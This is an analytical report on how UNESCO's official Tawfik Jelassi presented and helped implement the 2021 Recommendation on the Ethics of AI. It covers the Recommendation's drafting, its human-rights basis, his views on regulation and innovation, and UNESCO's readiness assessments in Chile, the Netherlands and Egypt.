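# Tawfik Jelassi on Implementing UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

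## What is the UNESCO Recommendation, and what is Jelassi's part in it?

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is a set of ethical standards for artificial intelligence (AI), addressed mainly to governments. It does not legally bind states. The General Conference of UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, adopted it on 23 November 2021, and the printed edition is dated 2022. Tawfik Jelassi, a Tunisian academic and former minister, presented the Recommendation to outside audiences as UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information, a post he held from July 2021 until early 2026.

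The Social and Human Sciences Sector of UNESCO's secretariat leads work on the Recommendation and its tools. UNESCO appointed Jelassi to head a different sector, Communication and Information, which works on free expression, media, access to information and digital transformation.

### How the text came about

Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, launched the project in 2018. Her staff could build on the work of UNESCO's standing panel of independent experts on the ethics of science and technology, known as COMEST, which published a report on robotics in 2017 and completed a preliminary study of AI in 2019. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a working paper for the drafters, describes that study as the technical basis for further work. In November 2019 the General Conference, the organisation's highest governing body, instructed the Director-General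 to prepare a recommendation and submit it two years later.

In March 2020 Azoulay appointed 24 experts from all of UNESCO's regions to write the Recommendation. The pandemic kept them from meeting in person, and they produced UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) in six weeks of work. They revised it after a public consultation that summer, and it went to governments in September. Forty-eight member states, about a quarter of the membership, sent comments.

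Experts nominated by the governments then negotiated the text online, from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that 102 member states took part. The April session covered only a small part of the draft, so the chairman, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, proposed a faster method for informal consultations between the two sessions. Delegates spent more than 40 hours in those consultations on over 300 amendments.

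Many of the disputes were over a word or two, and a couple of them bear on what Jelassi later had to present. Delegates removed language that treated access to information and being told about algorithmic processing as rights, because some governments wanted to keep to the list in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Privacy remained a right. Access to information is one of the subjects of the sector Jelassi was about to take over, so the final text gave him less support there than the earlier draft would have. Russia reserved its position on the readiness assessment and the ethical impact assessment, the tools with which UNESCO helps states apply the text, and argued that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Other delegates answered that UNESCO would work only with "interested Member States", a phrase they had already added.

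The wording was nearly final by the end of June. UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), which the meeting approved on 25 June, opens with almost the same paragraphs that the General Conference adopted five months later.

### What a "recommendation" is in law

In a UNESCO recommendation, as UNESCO explained to the drafters in 2020, the General Conference "formulates principles and norms" and invites member states to apply them through whatever laws or other steps fit their constitutional practice. A recommendation needs no ratification and, unlike a ratified convention, creates no duties under international law. It is meant to influence national law and habits gradually. UNESCO also invites states to report, generally every four years, on what they have done.

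The clause that puts the Recommendation into effect asks member states to apply it "on a voluntary basis". Russia proposed those words. Several delegations thought them superfluous, since everybody understood that the text was not binding, but they accepted them. When Russia and Iran wanted the passage on open data to refer to domestic legislation, a large majority refused, arguing that a non-binding text does not affect national law and that there was no reason to weaken the text. Governments can probably accept firm wording more easily when nobody can enforce it.

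So a state's membership of UNESCO is poor evidence of what it does about AI. The Recommendation's effect depends on the laws, offices and training that come afterwards, which is why so much of the later discussion, including Jelassi's contributions, is about implementation.

### Values, principles and policy areas

The Recommendation covers the whole life cycle of an AI system, from research and design through use to dismantling, and guides companies and other users as well as states. It has no fixed definition of AI, because the drafters expected any definition to go out of date. It applies to systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour".

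Its content comes in three layers, each more concrete than the one before. At the top are four values:

- respect for, and protection and promotion of, human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity;
- the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems;
- diversity and inclusiveness;
- life in peaceful, just and interconnected societies.

Part of the last value comes from Ubuntu, the African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. UNESCO's rapporteur recorded this after the United Kingdom asked where the paragraph came from.

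Ten principles turn the values into standards for the people who build, buy and use AI. They are proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight and determination; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; and governance that adapts over time and includes many kinds of participants. Some principles are quite specific. Under proportionality, for example, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and a human should have the final say when a decision may be a matter of life and death. The drafters accepted that values and principles will sometimes conflict, and said these conflicts should be assessed case by case, within the limits of human rights law.

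The Recommendation groups its measures for governments into eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance and stewardship, data policy, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being. Jelassi's sector specialises in the ninth area, communication and information.

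On a panel in February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Ethical AI* (2026), Jelassi named human oversight, non-discrimination, respect for cultural diversity and environmental sustainability as the principles that states must translate into action. This is fair enough as a short summary of the Recommendation, though it mixes two of the layers (diversity is a value in the text) and leaves out privacy and transparency. He also called the text "so far the only global recommendation of its kind". That claim depends on the word "global", because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already had a recommendation on AI, which the negotiators of the UNESCO text listed among the existing frameworks. But the OECD is a much smaller body, made up mostly of rich countries.

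### Why some speakers say 193 states and others 194

UNESCO had 193 member states when it adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. Jelassi used that figure in 2026, and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, also uses it in *WSIS Action Line C10*. The figure is correct as a count of UNESCO's members, but the number of governments that worked on the text was closer to a hundred.

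The membership has since grown to 194, the number France's foreign ministry gave in October 2025 (France Diplomatie, *UNESCO*). Dumitriu's *Ethics and AI* correctly describes the Recommendation as applicable to all 194 members, but it would be wrong to say that 194 states adopted it.

The extra state is the United States. It had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and followed the 2021 negotiations as a non-member observer, as the Holy See did, so it had no vote on the adoption. It rejoined in July 2023, and the Recommendation has covered it since then because the text is addressed to "Member States" without naming them. In July 2025 the American government announced that it would leave again, with effect from 31 December 2026. On that timetable, the country is still a member in early December 2026. Its departure will not end any legal duty, because the Recommendation created none, but UNESCO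 will no longer be asking the country where many of the largest AI developers are based to apply the text.

### Jelassi's career and his post

Jelassi is a specialist in how organisations take up technology, not a lawyer or a philosopher. He holds a doctorate in information systems from New York University and has written books about electronic business and digital strategy. Before joining UNESCO, he taught technology management at INSEAD, near Paris, and from 2000 to 2013 was professor and dean at the business school of the École Nationale des Ponts et Chaussées in Paris (IMD, 2021). He also chaired the board of Ooredoo Tunisia, the country's leading mobile operator. In 2014 and 2015 he was Tunisia's minister for higher education, scientific research and information and communication technologies, in the government that managed the transition to democracy. He then taught strategy and technology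 management at IMD, a business school in Lausanne, until June 2021.

Some accounts have him at UNESCO from April 2021, when it announced his appointment. The Broadband Commission's *Dr. Tawfik Jelassi*, an official biography, gives 1 July as the date he took up the post, six days after the negotiators had finished. The head of the Social and Human Sciences Sector and her team had supported the negotiators throughout. When UNESCO later issued a brochure to explain the text, the opening message came from Gabriela Ramos, as head of that sector. At the panel of February 2026, a UNESCO colleague, Tim Curtis, introduced Jelassi as a pivotal figure in the organisation's work on AI ethics. That may well be true of the years after adoption, but he arrived too late to have played that role in the drafting.

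Jelassi no longer holds the post. On 30 January 2026 UNESCO named Mariya Gabriel, a former Bulgarian foreign minister and European commissioner, as his successor, starting at the beginning of March, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria's Maria Gabriel appointed assistant director-general of Unesco* (2026). An organisation chart from Japan's education ministry, MEXT's *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2026), lists her in the position in April, and she was speaking in public under the title by June, as Xinhua's *L'UNESCO salue les efforts de la Chine en faveur de l'accessibilité* (2026) shows. The moderator and the programme of the February panel were therefore right to use Jelassi's title, but he was in his last weeks in office. The April chart also shows the top post in the Social and Human Sciences Sector as vacant, so within a few months both sectors had lost the people who had spoken for them in the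 Recommendation's first years.

### The record of his remarks

An official at this level speaks in public all the time, and the texts that show how Jelassi talked about AI ethics are only a small sample of that:

- an opinion article of 21 September 2023 on the news site Euronews, Jelassi (2023), in *Judges are on the frontline of the pushback against AI harms*, which makes the case for training judges, prosecutors and public servants;
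- an interview from 2024;
- opening remarks, also from 2024, at the launch of UNESCO's guidelines on AI in the courts, transcribed in Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*;
- his answers on the panel of 20 February 2026, at the AI summit that India hosted.

None of the four items dates from the first year and a half after adoption, when UNESCO was working out how to apply the Recommendation. Two of them are about courts, so the sample may overstate how much of Jelassi's work concerned judges.

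The article is the most reliable of the four sources, since Jelassi signed it and an editor published it as written text. The panels need more care because Digital Watch, a site that follows digital policy, produces its transcripts by machine. In the 2026 transcript the moderator addresses Jelassi as "ADG jealousy" (ADG is short for Assistant Director-General), his name is spelled differently from page to page, and one sentence by another speaker appears six times in a row. Software that makes these errors can also drop a "not". The general sense of his answers is still clear, and it is safe to attribute to him a phrase that fits the rest of the answer, such as "ethical by design", but not a single odd word.

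AI produced both the 2026 transcript and the summary above it. The summary tidies what Jelassi said, even in its quotations, so only the transcript is fit to quote. For example, where the transcript has Jelassi looking for the contradiction "more between innovation and regulation", the summary has a short slogan in quotation marks.

He also tended to speak without a script. At the 2024 launch, according to Digital Watch's transcript, he told the audience, "My team prepared the whole speech for me", then put it aside to save time. His remarks are therefore better evidence of his own emphasis than a prepared text would be, but less reliable for numbers. The figures he gave on stage for judges trained and countries reached should be checked against a UNESCO document before anyone relies on them.

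## Why does Jelassi rest AI ethics on human rights, and where does regulation fit?

In his 2023 article, Jelassi called for "human-rights-based, ethical regulation of artificial intelligence". He assumed that the Recommendation had settled the choice of human rights as the foundation, and did not defend it against alternatives. But the rest of the article depends on a practical reason for that choice. Human rights are already law in many countries, so a judge can apply them to an AI system before parliament has passed any act about AI, which would be much harder to do with a list of ethical principles.

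### From dignity to rights to principles

UNESCO's text treats dignity as the foundation of human rights. Paragraph 13 defines human dignity as the "intrinsic and equal worth of each individual human being", regardless of race, gender, age, religion or disability. Paragraph 14 rules out harming or subordinating any person or community at any stage of an AI system's life. It also leaves people free to decide what a good quality of life means for them, as long as nobody's rights are violated. Paragraph 15 forbids treating people who receive care or other help from AI systems, such as children, older people and the ill, as objects. Paragraph 16 requires governments, companies, universities and international organisations to respect human rights instruments in their work on AI.

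The Recommendation can say "must", even though states apply it voluntarily, because many of the duties come from human rights treaties. The preamble lists the main ones, including the two International Covenants of 1966, and these treaties bind the states that have ratified them. Paragraph 141 says that the Recommendation does not replace or alter such obligations. A government can disregard the Recommendation without breaking international law, but if it uses AI to discriminate against its citizens, it may well be breaking a treaty. Companies have weaker obligations because these treaties bind states and mostly reach companies through national law.

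UNESCO seems to have strengthened this legal basis during drafting. In an early version, UNESCO (2020) placed the framework "at the intersection of" ethics, human rights, law and several other things, and noted that ethical principles are not necessarily legal norms. In the adopted preamble, the framework "finds its basis" in law and human rights, with ethics listed after them, and the principles are meant to help states write "rights-based policy measures and legal norms".

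Human oversight follows from this basis because a right offers little protection if nobody has to answer for violating it. Under the Recommendation, states should ensure that they can always trace responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity, including when a victim seeks a remedy (paragraph 35). People can delegate a decision to a machine, but they remain accountable for the result (paragraph 36). States should not give AI systems legal personality (paragraph 68), because that might let a company blame its software. Oversight also extends beyond individuals to "inclusive public oversight" (paragraph 35).

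The principle of non-discrimination applies the equal worth of every person, stated in paragraph 13, to what AI systems do. Paragraph 29 calls for "all reasonable efforts" to avoid biased outcomes, which is weaker than a ban, but also for an effective remedy for the people affected.

The Recommendation's principle of proportionality comes from human rights law, which lets a state restrict many rights if the restriction has a lawful basis and is necessary and proportionate. Paragraph 11 restates that rule, and paragraphs 25 and 26 extend it to the decision whether to use AI. Anyone who chooses an AI method should be able to show that it suits a legitimate aim, does not violate human rights, fits the context, and has a sound scientific basis. Under paragraph 57, a state should prohibit the use of a system if a public authority finds that it would violate the state's human rights obligations.

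### The four features Jelassi named

At the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, Jelassi listed four features: human oversight, non-discrimination, environmental sustainability and cultural diversity. Human oversight and non-discrimination follow directly from dignity and rights. Environmental sustainability has a separate basis, because paragraph 17 of the Recommendation describes ecosystems as a necessity for "humanity and other living beings". Cultural diversity (paragraphs 19 to 21) ranks below human rights. Under paragraph 65, states should take local custom and religion into account, but subject to the "precedence and universality of human rights". Jelassi's list does not mention this order of priority.

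It also leaves out proportionality. This is probably the most serious omission in a discussion of regulation, because proportionality gives a government grounds to refuse a system altogether.

Jelassi does not use the words "human rights" in either of his answers in Digital Watch's transcript. The moderator had just defined ethical AI as AI that respects human rights, human dignity and fundamental freedoms, so he may have seen no need to repeat it. Still, the evidence that he rested AI ethics on rights comes from 2023, not 2026.

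### The 2023 case for regulation

Jelassi's September 2023 article describes a change in attitudes towards regulating AI and declares that "the moment is finally ripe." Generative AI had forced governments and companies to pay attention, and policymakers had become aware that year of the harm unregulated AI could do. Companies that used to be wary of regulation now favoured government oversight, and the EU and North American countries were proposing laws.

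Jelassi offered governments the Recommendation as a "comprehensive and solid blueprint" for regulation, resting on "universally accepted values and principles". But laws and institutions take years to develop, and people were already suffering harm, so he thought judges and prosecutors should use existing law in the meantime. He therefore argued for training them.

The argument is coherent, but its opening claim that "We are finally all on the same page" was too optimistic for 2023, and a company can favour oversight in general while fighting any particular rule. The rules still hadn't caught up three years later. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI is Developing Faster than Rules Can Keep Up* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was still asking governments for globally harmonised rules in July 2026. In September, Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general,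 told the organisation's own forum on AI ethics that "governance struggles to keep pace", according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). The long wait for new law supports Jelassi's case for using existing law.

It is fair to call the Recommendation a "blueprint" if that means a description of what laws should achieve. It calls on governments to provide a regulatory framework for ethical impact assessments (paragraph 53), strong enforcement and redress (paragraph 55), and liability rules where they are needed (paragraph 68). But it sets no penalties and does not sort AI uses into classes of risk the way the EU's AI Act does, so legislators would have to add those parts.

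Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, objected to the claim about universal values on the 2026 panel. She disliked attaching the word "ethics" to technology at all, because she saw no prospect of bringing everyone to the same ethical values. Jelassi did not give this answer, but human rights are a reasonable reply to her, because governments can be held to a treaty they have ratified even if they don't share an ethical outlook.

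### Ethics, trust and wider use

When the moderator in India asked about the gaps between principles and practice, Jelassi first addressed the session's title, which referred to balancing innovation and ethics. He saw no contradiction between the two, but placed it "more between innovation and regulation". He said that creative people need free minds and that nobody should constrain them. Drawing on his time as chairman of a telecom operator, he said the company's access to customers' private data made regulation "paramount", but added that "we don't want regulation that hinders innovation".

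Jelassi argues that people will respect and trust an AI system more if its developers build ethical reflection into its design. That trust will lead more people to use the system, and it will spread more widely through society. He therefore concludes that ethics and innovation "reinforce each other".

Jelassi gave no evidence for the chain, but other speakers offered some support. Paula Goldman, who is responsible for ethical use at the software company Salesforce, said customers want to know how they can tell if something goes wrong, and will not expand their use of AI they cannot rely on. She has an interest in that conclusion because her company sells such systems, but she also sees what buyers ask.

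This argument is weak when the person who buys a system is not the person it affects. A police force may be satisfied with facial recognition that identifies the wrong man, an example from Jelassi's 2023 article, and the supplier loses nothing if that man distrusts the system. Rights are supposed to protect him whether or not the product sells. Buyers also need a way to tell a trustworthy system from one that is only advertised as trustworthy. Paragraph 12 of the Recommendation is more careful on this point than Jelassi was. It states that people should have "good reason to trust" AI systems, with thorough monitoring throughout a system's life as an essential condition. Audits and certification can provide that, but somebody has to require them. Jelassi's argument for ethics without much regulation therefore seems to depend on some regulation.

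### What "ethical by design" asks for

Jelassi called the practical side of this "ethical by design". Developers should do the ethical work *ex ante*, before a system causes harm, rather than *ex post*, when they have to go back and look for biases in the models and the data. He described this as something UNESCO often says. Digital Watch's *UNESCO panel calls for ethics to be core of emerging tech* reports that Dafna Feinholz, UNESCO's head of bioethics and the ethics of science, made the same point at a UN conference in Geneva.

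The Recommendation contains the idea, though not the exact phrase. Paragraph 8 sets the aim of embedding ethics in all stages of a system's life, and under paragraph 51 developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before release. But the Recommendation also recommends monitoring after release, investigation of harm and redress. A system that was fair in testing can go wrong in a new setting, so "not ex post" is bad advice if taken literally. Jelassi probably meant only that developers should not plan to rely on correcting problems afterwards.

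Ghosh explained in more detail than Jelassi how this would work. She wanted products to be checked against agreed standards at every stage from design to sale, then tested in a sandbox, a controlled trial in which developers can observe a product's effects.

Jelassi also said that there is "no one size fits all". UNESCO can supply an overarching framework, but each country has to apply it in its own context. Abdullah Alghamdi, president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, took much the same position at the September forum in Riyadh. Xinhua reported that he called for common principles, with policies tailored to national priorities and cultures. This position is so general that it is hard to disagree with, and a government could cite "context" to explain why its courts need a local language version of a tool, or why a minority should have less protection from surveillance. Paragraph 65 allows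 only the first, a limit that neither man mentioned in these remarks.

### Do the 2023 and 2026 statements agree?

Jelassi's statements on regulation seem inconsistent on a quick reading. In 2023 he wanted governments to regulate AI, and in 2026 he said it was regulation that conflicts with innovation.

The two statements agree if he objected only to regulation that hinders innovation, which is the better reading. It fits his own qualification, and the word "paramount" would be strange from someone who opposed all regulation. Between the two dates, he also showed that he was comfortable with governments making rules. Asked about digital platforms in G20's *UNESCO offers recommendations for regulation and national policies on AI* (2024), he said that UNESCO has no regulatory power but gives recommendations "that can be transformed into national policies", and he compared this with the access-to-information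 laws it had helped more than 130 countries put in place.

The Recommendation takes a similar position. According to its preamble, addressing risks "should not hamper innovation and development". The experts' draft of September 2020 already had nearly the same clause (UNESCO, 2020), so the governments that negotiated the text did not add it as a late concession to industry. Paragraph 56 includes the specific concern that certification could place an "excessive administrative burden" on small firms, start-ups and researchers.

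Jelassi did not say which rules hinder innovation, who should judge that, or whether the EU's AI Act was among them, although a member of the European Parliament was on the panel with him. He also did not say what should happen when a rule both slows innovation and protects a right. Under the Recommendation, the right should normally take priority, because any limit on it has to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. In his 2023 article he leans toward that view, but his 2026 answer leaves the question open, and a company lobbying against a law could quote it in support.

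### The other speakers on regulation

The moderator, Mariagrazia Squicciarini, an economist who runs the executive office of the Social and Human Sciences Sector, had already in effect disagreed with Jelassi in her opening remarks. She gave the drug industry as an example of heavy regulation and said she had never seen a study proving that regulation had reduced its innovation, productivity or pay, though she allowed that she might just not know of one. An article from Rotterdam School of Management makes the same comparison in defence of the Recommendation.

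Such studies do exist. In a well-known 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman blamed a 1962 tightening of American drug law for a steep fall in the number of new medicines, and economists have argued since about how much of the fall the law caused. A better form of the comparison is that drug regulation has drawbacks, but most people accept them because they want to be able to trust medicines. That is close to Jelassi's point about trust, except that trust in medicines comes partly from the regulator.

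Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, agreed that innovation and ethics are not opposed, but disagreed about timing. He said Europe had let social media spread without regulation and was only now debating age limits, misinformation and labels for deepfakes, when some of the consequences were already "unmodifiable". He described the AI Act as an attempt to regulate sooner. It requires good data, cybersecurity and human control in sensitive areas such as health care, justice and the management of workers, and it bans a few uses, including some predictive policing and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

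Benifei and Jelassi both wanted action before AI causes harm, but Jelassi's "ethical by design" relies mainly on the developer, while Benifei wanted the legislator to tell the developer what the design must include. Benifei argued that companies exist to make a profit for their owners, so society cannot leave the matter to their judgement. Jelassi made a similar point later in the session, when he warned that without informed policymakers some companies would go "for the buck". NeGD's *Trust Must Be Designed, Not Assumed*, a blog post on an Indian government site, blends the two positions and presents risk-based regulation built in from the start as the message of the whole session, although the call for regulation was Benifei's.

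Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University and a member of UNESCO's network of AI ethics experts, questioned the contrast between regulation and innovation. She thought of regulation as something people build, and can therefore try out, evaluate and change, while people who draw the contrast tend to assume that regulation only forbids things. Paragraph 69 of the Recommendation reflects the same idea by encouraging states to test draft rules in sandboxes before adopting them.

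### Is technology neutral?

In his second answer Jelassi said that "technology is neutral it depends what humans make out of it". Dignum told him she disagreed, because all technology contains its makers' choices and data. Earlier, she had given the example of AI, which she said grew out of a Western tradition that identifies intelligence with individual thought. People working from the Ubuntu tradition, she said, would have built something quite different. Jelassi did not reply, and the session moved on to audience questions.

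The Recommendation mostly supports Dignum. Its preamble refers to biases that AI technologies "can embed and exacerbate", and paragraph 2(c) to algorithms' potential to reproduce and reinforce existing biases. Under paragraph 66, states should make developers combat stereotyping in AI systems "whether by design or by negligence", so a system can be unfair even if nobody meant it to be and no user misused it. Jelassi could cite paragraph 31, under which AI technologies may help or hinder sustainable development "depending on how they are applied", but that passage is about the effects of use and does not suggest that the systems start out neutral.

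Jelassi's claim that technology is neutral until somebody uses it also conflicts with his own argument. If it were true, developers would have little to make ethical by design and no reason to look for bias in models and datasets, as he had proposed half an hour earlier. The most charitable reading is that by "what humans make out of it" he meant designers as well as users, and wanted to keep the responsibility with people. The Recommendation also keeps responsibility with people, in paragraphs 36, 42 and 68, but without calling the technology neutral. For example, the people who built and bought a biased hiring system are responsible for it even though the system itself isn't neutral.

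## How does UNESCO assess a country's readiness, and how has Jelassi described it?

Jelassi told the panel in India that "no one size fits all". A country with a data protection authority and several AI laboratories needs different help from a country where most villages have no internet. UNESCO tells such cases apart with its Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire that a national team fills in and turns into a public report with recommendations.

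In paragraph 49 of the Recommendation, UNESCO recognises that states will be at "different stages of readiness" and promises this tool to help interested states find out where they stand. It also treats readiness as "a dynamic status", so a country may need more than one assessment.

The paragraph lists nine aspects of readiness, from scientific to cultural, which UNESCO's staff grouped into five dimensions for the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023). More than 20 outside experts then helped revise the draft. UNESCO launched the tool in Prague on 13 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Generative AI does not appear in any of its questions, but Jelassi opened his article with it nine months after the launch.

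### How an assessment runs

UNESCO's field offices and headquarters choose the countries, or a government asks for an assessment. UNESCO then seeks support from senior politicians, because the work depends on data from ministries, and sets up a national team. The model team includes a UNESCO specialist from the Social and Human Sciences Sector, a member of the country's National Commission for UNESCO, officials from the ministry in charge of AI and from other ministries, academics, and people from civil society and business. It does not include a representative of Jelassi's sector. An independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment with the team's support.

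The work begins with a national launch, where UNESCO trains the team and they agree on a timetable. The team may meet again halfway through to deal with missing data. At a final workshop, it presents a draft report to a wider group and collects comments. The finished report describes where the country stands on each dimension and includes a roadmap naming the institutions the country should build or strengthen. UNESCO publishes the report in its online observatory, and the government can come back later for a new assessment. Each country can adapt this example process to its circumstances and budget.

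Government officials contribute data that nobody else has, but their involvement also weakens the assessment, because they sit on the team that judges their own work and help write a roadmap meant to reflect "the priorities of the country". A government that uses AI to watch its critics probably won't make addressing that a priority. Academics and civil society groups on the team can object, provided that the team includes the critics among them.

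The ethical impact assessment checks a single AI system, such as a program a ministry wants to buy, against the Recommendation's values and principles. UNESCO presents the assessment to the national team at the final workshop so the team can discuss whether and how to adopt it.

### What the questions cover

The questionnaire opens with five general questions, such as which ministries are responsible for AI and whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them. Questions on the five dimensions follow. The team answers some questions in words, with links to laws and policies, and others with figures, many of them from existing databases.

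| Dimension | Example of a question | Example of a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Can people use the freedom of information act to ask how public bodies use AI? | Score on a cybersecurity index |
| Social and cultural | Is there data to train AI systems in the country's indigenous languages? | Gap between men's and women's internet use |
| Economic | Does the country have a strategy for AI's effects on jobs? | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills |
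| Scientific and educational | Are there rules on training teachers to teach the ethics of technology? | AI patents per head |
| Technological | Does the country take part in setting AI standards? | Share of people with electricity |

The legal dimension covers ethics in the most depth. If the country has a national AI strategy, the team answers ten follow-up questions about it, including whether it refers to human rights and whether it has a budget. For almost every law, the team also reports whether anyone has checked that it works. This information is much more useful than a list of statutes, because a country can copy a data protection act from abroad and never enforce it.

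Many of the figures, however, measure the size of a country's AI industry, which is a poor guide to how responsibly anyone there uses AI. They include contributions to AI projects on the software site GitHub and the number of "Kaggle grandmasters" (top-ranked competitors on a data science website) per head. A country could do well on all of these and still allow social scoring. UNESCO's reason for including them is that a country needs an AI industry to develop AI suited to its own population. This is plausible, but a small country that imports nearly all its AI probably needs good purchasing rules more than it needs top data scientists. The legal dimension does cover purchasing, including whether officials need special approval to buy an AI system and whether ethics is part of vendor certification.

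### Jelassi's two descriptions

In his September 2023 article, Jelassi wrote that UNESCO would first test the "resilience" of a country's existing laws, then assess how much technical skill its officials and public bodies have. He did not name the methodology, but his wording is close to UNESCO's description of the methodology's purpose.

Jelassi described roughly the legal dimension of the assessment. That dimension also covers public servants' skills, through one question with two follow-ups about digital skills programmes. He left out language, gender, education, the economy, the environment and infrastructure, so his readers would not learn that the team also counts data centres. He also put the steps in an order that the methodology does not have, and wrote as if UNESCO did the assessing, though the consultant and the national team do most of it. He was arguing for training judges and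 public servants, and he picked the parts of the assessment that lead to that conclusion.

A year later, in his interview with the G20 website during a meeting in Maceió, Brazil, he spoke of a "toolbox" that countries use to assess their own readiness. He said this practical approach was essential so that the Recommendation "doesn't just remain on paper". This description is closer to the methodology about who does the assessment, but much vaguer about what it involves. He didn't mention the consultation, the report or the roadmap, which governments are free to ignore. Ministries and parliaments decide whether an assessment leads to any action.

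In the published text of the same answer, Jelassi says that UNESCO approved the Recommendation in 2018, but it did so in 2021. The mistake probably comes from the project's launch in 2018. Jelassi had given the correct year in his 2023 article, so either he misspoke in the interview or editing removed a few of his words.

### Chile, Jelassi's example

Jelassi's article names Chile as the country "advancing in this process". Chile was the first country to publish a readiness report, according to TNO Vector's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* (2025).

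In a submission to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, UNESCO (2025) summarised the main finding. Chile's ministries did not coordinate clearly on the quality and management of data, so agencies could not share information quickly and securely. UNESCO blamed this for several other gaps:

- Chile had no policy on AI and the environment.
- The public sector knew too little about how to govern technology.
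- The government lacked information about the ethical effects of technology on children, women and sexual minorities.

The explanation seems a little stretched, since better data sharing would not by itself give a country an environmental policy. But the gaps are specific enough for a government to act on.

Jelassi wrote that Chile "unveiled a new AI strategy" in June 2023, "developed hand-in-hand with UNESCO". The date is doubtful, because Chile adopted its first national AI policy in October 2021, shortly before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, and published a revised policy in May 2024. Whatever the government presented in June 2023 was probably a stage in that revision.

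Aisen Etcheverry, then Chile's science minister, described the results in UN News' *How to develop ‘ethical AI’ and avoid potential dangers* (February 2024). The government had issued instructions to its agencies on using AI responsibly, which she compared to an executive order. It was also consulting experts on an AI bill. She hoped to present the bill to Congress in March, and the government presented it in May.

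The instructions fit well with the finding that the public sector knew little about how to govern technology, but the bill is harder to connect with any of the findings. Etcheverry credited UNESCO's text with helping the government to "develop critical thinking about AI, and regulations". This is a more modest claim than Jelassi's, and she did not mention the readiness assessment in the interview. She also said that Chile already had research centres, expertise in government and companies working with AI when ChatGPT arrived. Chile was therefore an easy case, and its experience may not apply to countries that start with much less.

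Etcheverry's example of good practice was a model that the social benefits agency uses to predict which people are least likely to claim money they are entitled to. The agency then sends someone to visit them. This sounds like a good use of AI, but it also means the state profiles poor people, in a country whose assessment had found too little information about effects on vulnerable groups. An agency could use the ethical impact assessment to examine this kind of system, but Etcheverry did not say whether anyone had.

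### The Netherlands and Egypt

TNO Vector, part of the Dutch research organisation TNO, carried out the Netherlands' assessment for the ministries of education and the interior. The report, published in May 2025, was the first from a European country. The researchers collected about a hundred indicators and held two workshops in 2024 with officials, academics, an employers' federation and a legal non-profit, among others.

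They found that the country was in a strong position. It had invested early in AI, followed EU law closely, and scored above average in international rankings of online government, AI research investment and cybersecurity. The report also credits the government's central register of algorithms with strengthening public trust. Its recommendations emphasise continued attention to AI governance.

UNESCO says the assessment is not meant to rank countries, though TNO Vector still wrote in its headline that the Netherlands "scores well". Most of what the country scored well on was already in place before the report, so the assessment mainly confirmed that existing policy was good. It may have been more useful to other governments. Tom Barbereau, who led the research, said countries had already asked, through UNESCO, how to apply the method themselves.

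Egypt's record is more mixed. *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research* (Farahat, 2026) lists a 2023 charter for responsible AI, a second national AI strategy from January 2025, an open data policy from September 2025, and a new centre for personal data protection. Farahat, the lead expert for Egypt's 2025 readiness report, still wants comprehensive frameworks for AI governance, data protection and ethics. His essay is about AI in science and does not summarise the readiness report, but he knows the country's gaps well. The charter came two years before the report, so it cannot have resulted from it. The assessment may have influenced the later measures, though Farahat does not claim that it did.

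### How many countries?

The number of countries rises from 50 in 2023 to over 70 in 2025, but the accounts count different things.

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 50 | Countries UNESCO planned to help with AI policy that year | Jelassi |
| September 2024 | More than 60 | Countries UNESCO was helping to apply the Recommendation | G20 |
| May 2025 | Over 60 | Countries preparing a readiness report | TNO Vector |
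| November 2025 | Over 70 | Countries carrying out the assessment | UNESCO |

Jelassi's numbers are for countries that receive support, which could mean anything from advice to a full assessment. The figure of over 70 is for assessments and probably includes completed ones, since Chile's was done two years earlier.

Donors pay for much of this work. UNESCO lists 15 countries in three rounds of funding from the Patrick McGovern Foundation, 24 with money from Japan, and 18 in a European Commission project that also tests the ethical impact assessment. That makes 57, if no country appears twice. The number of assessments therefore depends on grants as well as government interest.

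There are fewer published reports than assessments. Besides the reports for Chile, the Netherlands and Egypt, there is the UN Development Programme's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). India launched its report in February 2026, at the summit where Jelassi spoke, after consultations with more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). UNESCO has also quoted results from Senegal, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya. That makes nine countries, and there are surely others.

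The UN Development Programme (UNDP) also has its own readiness assessment. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of these assessments, with 10 more under way. Adding them to UNESCO's total would mix two methods and could count some countries twice.

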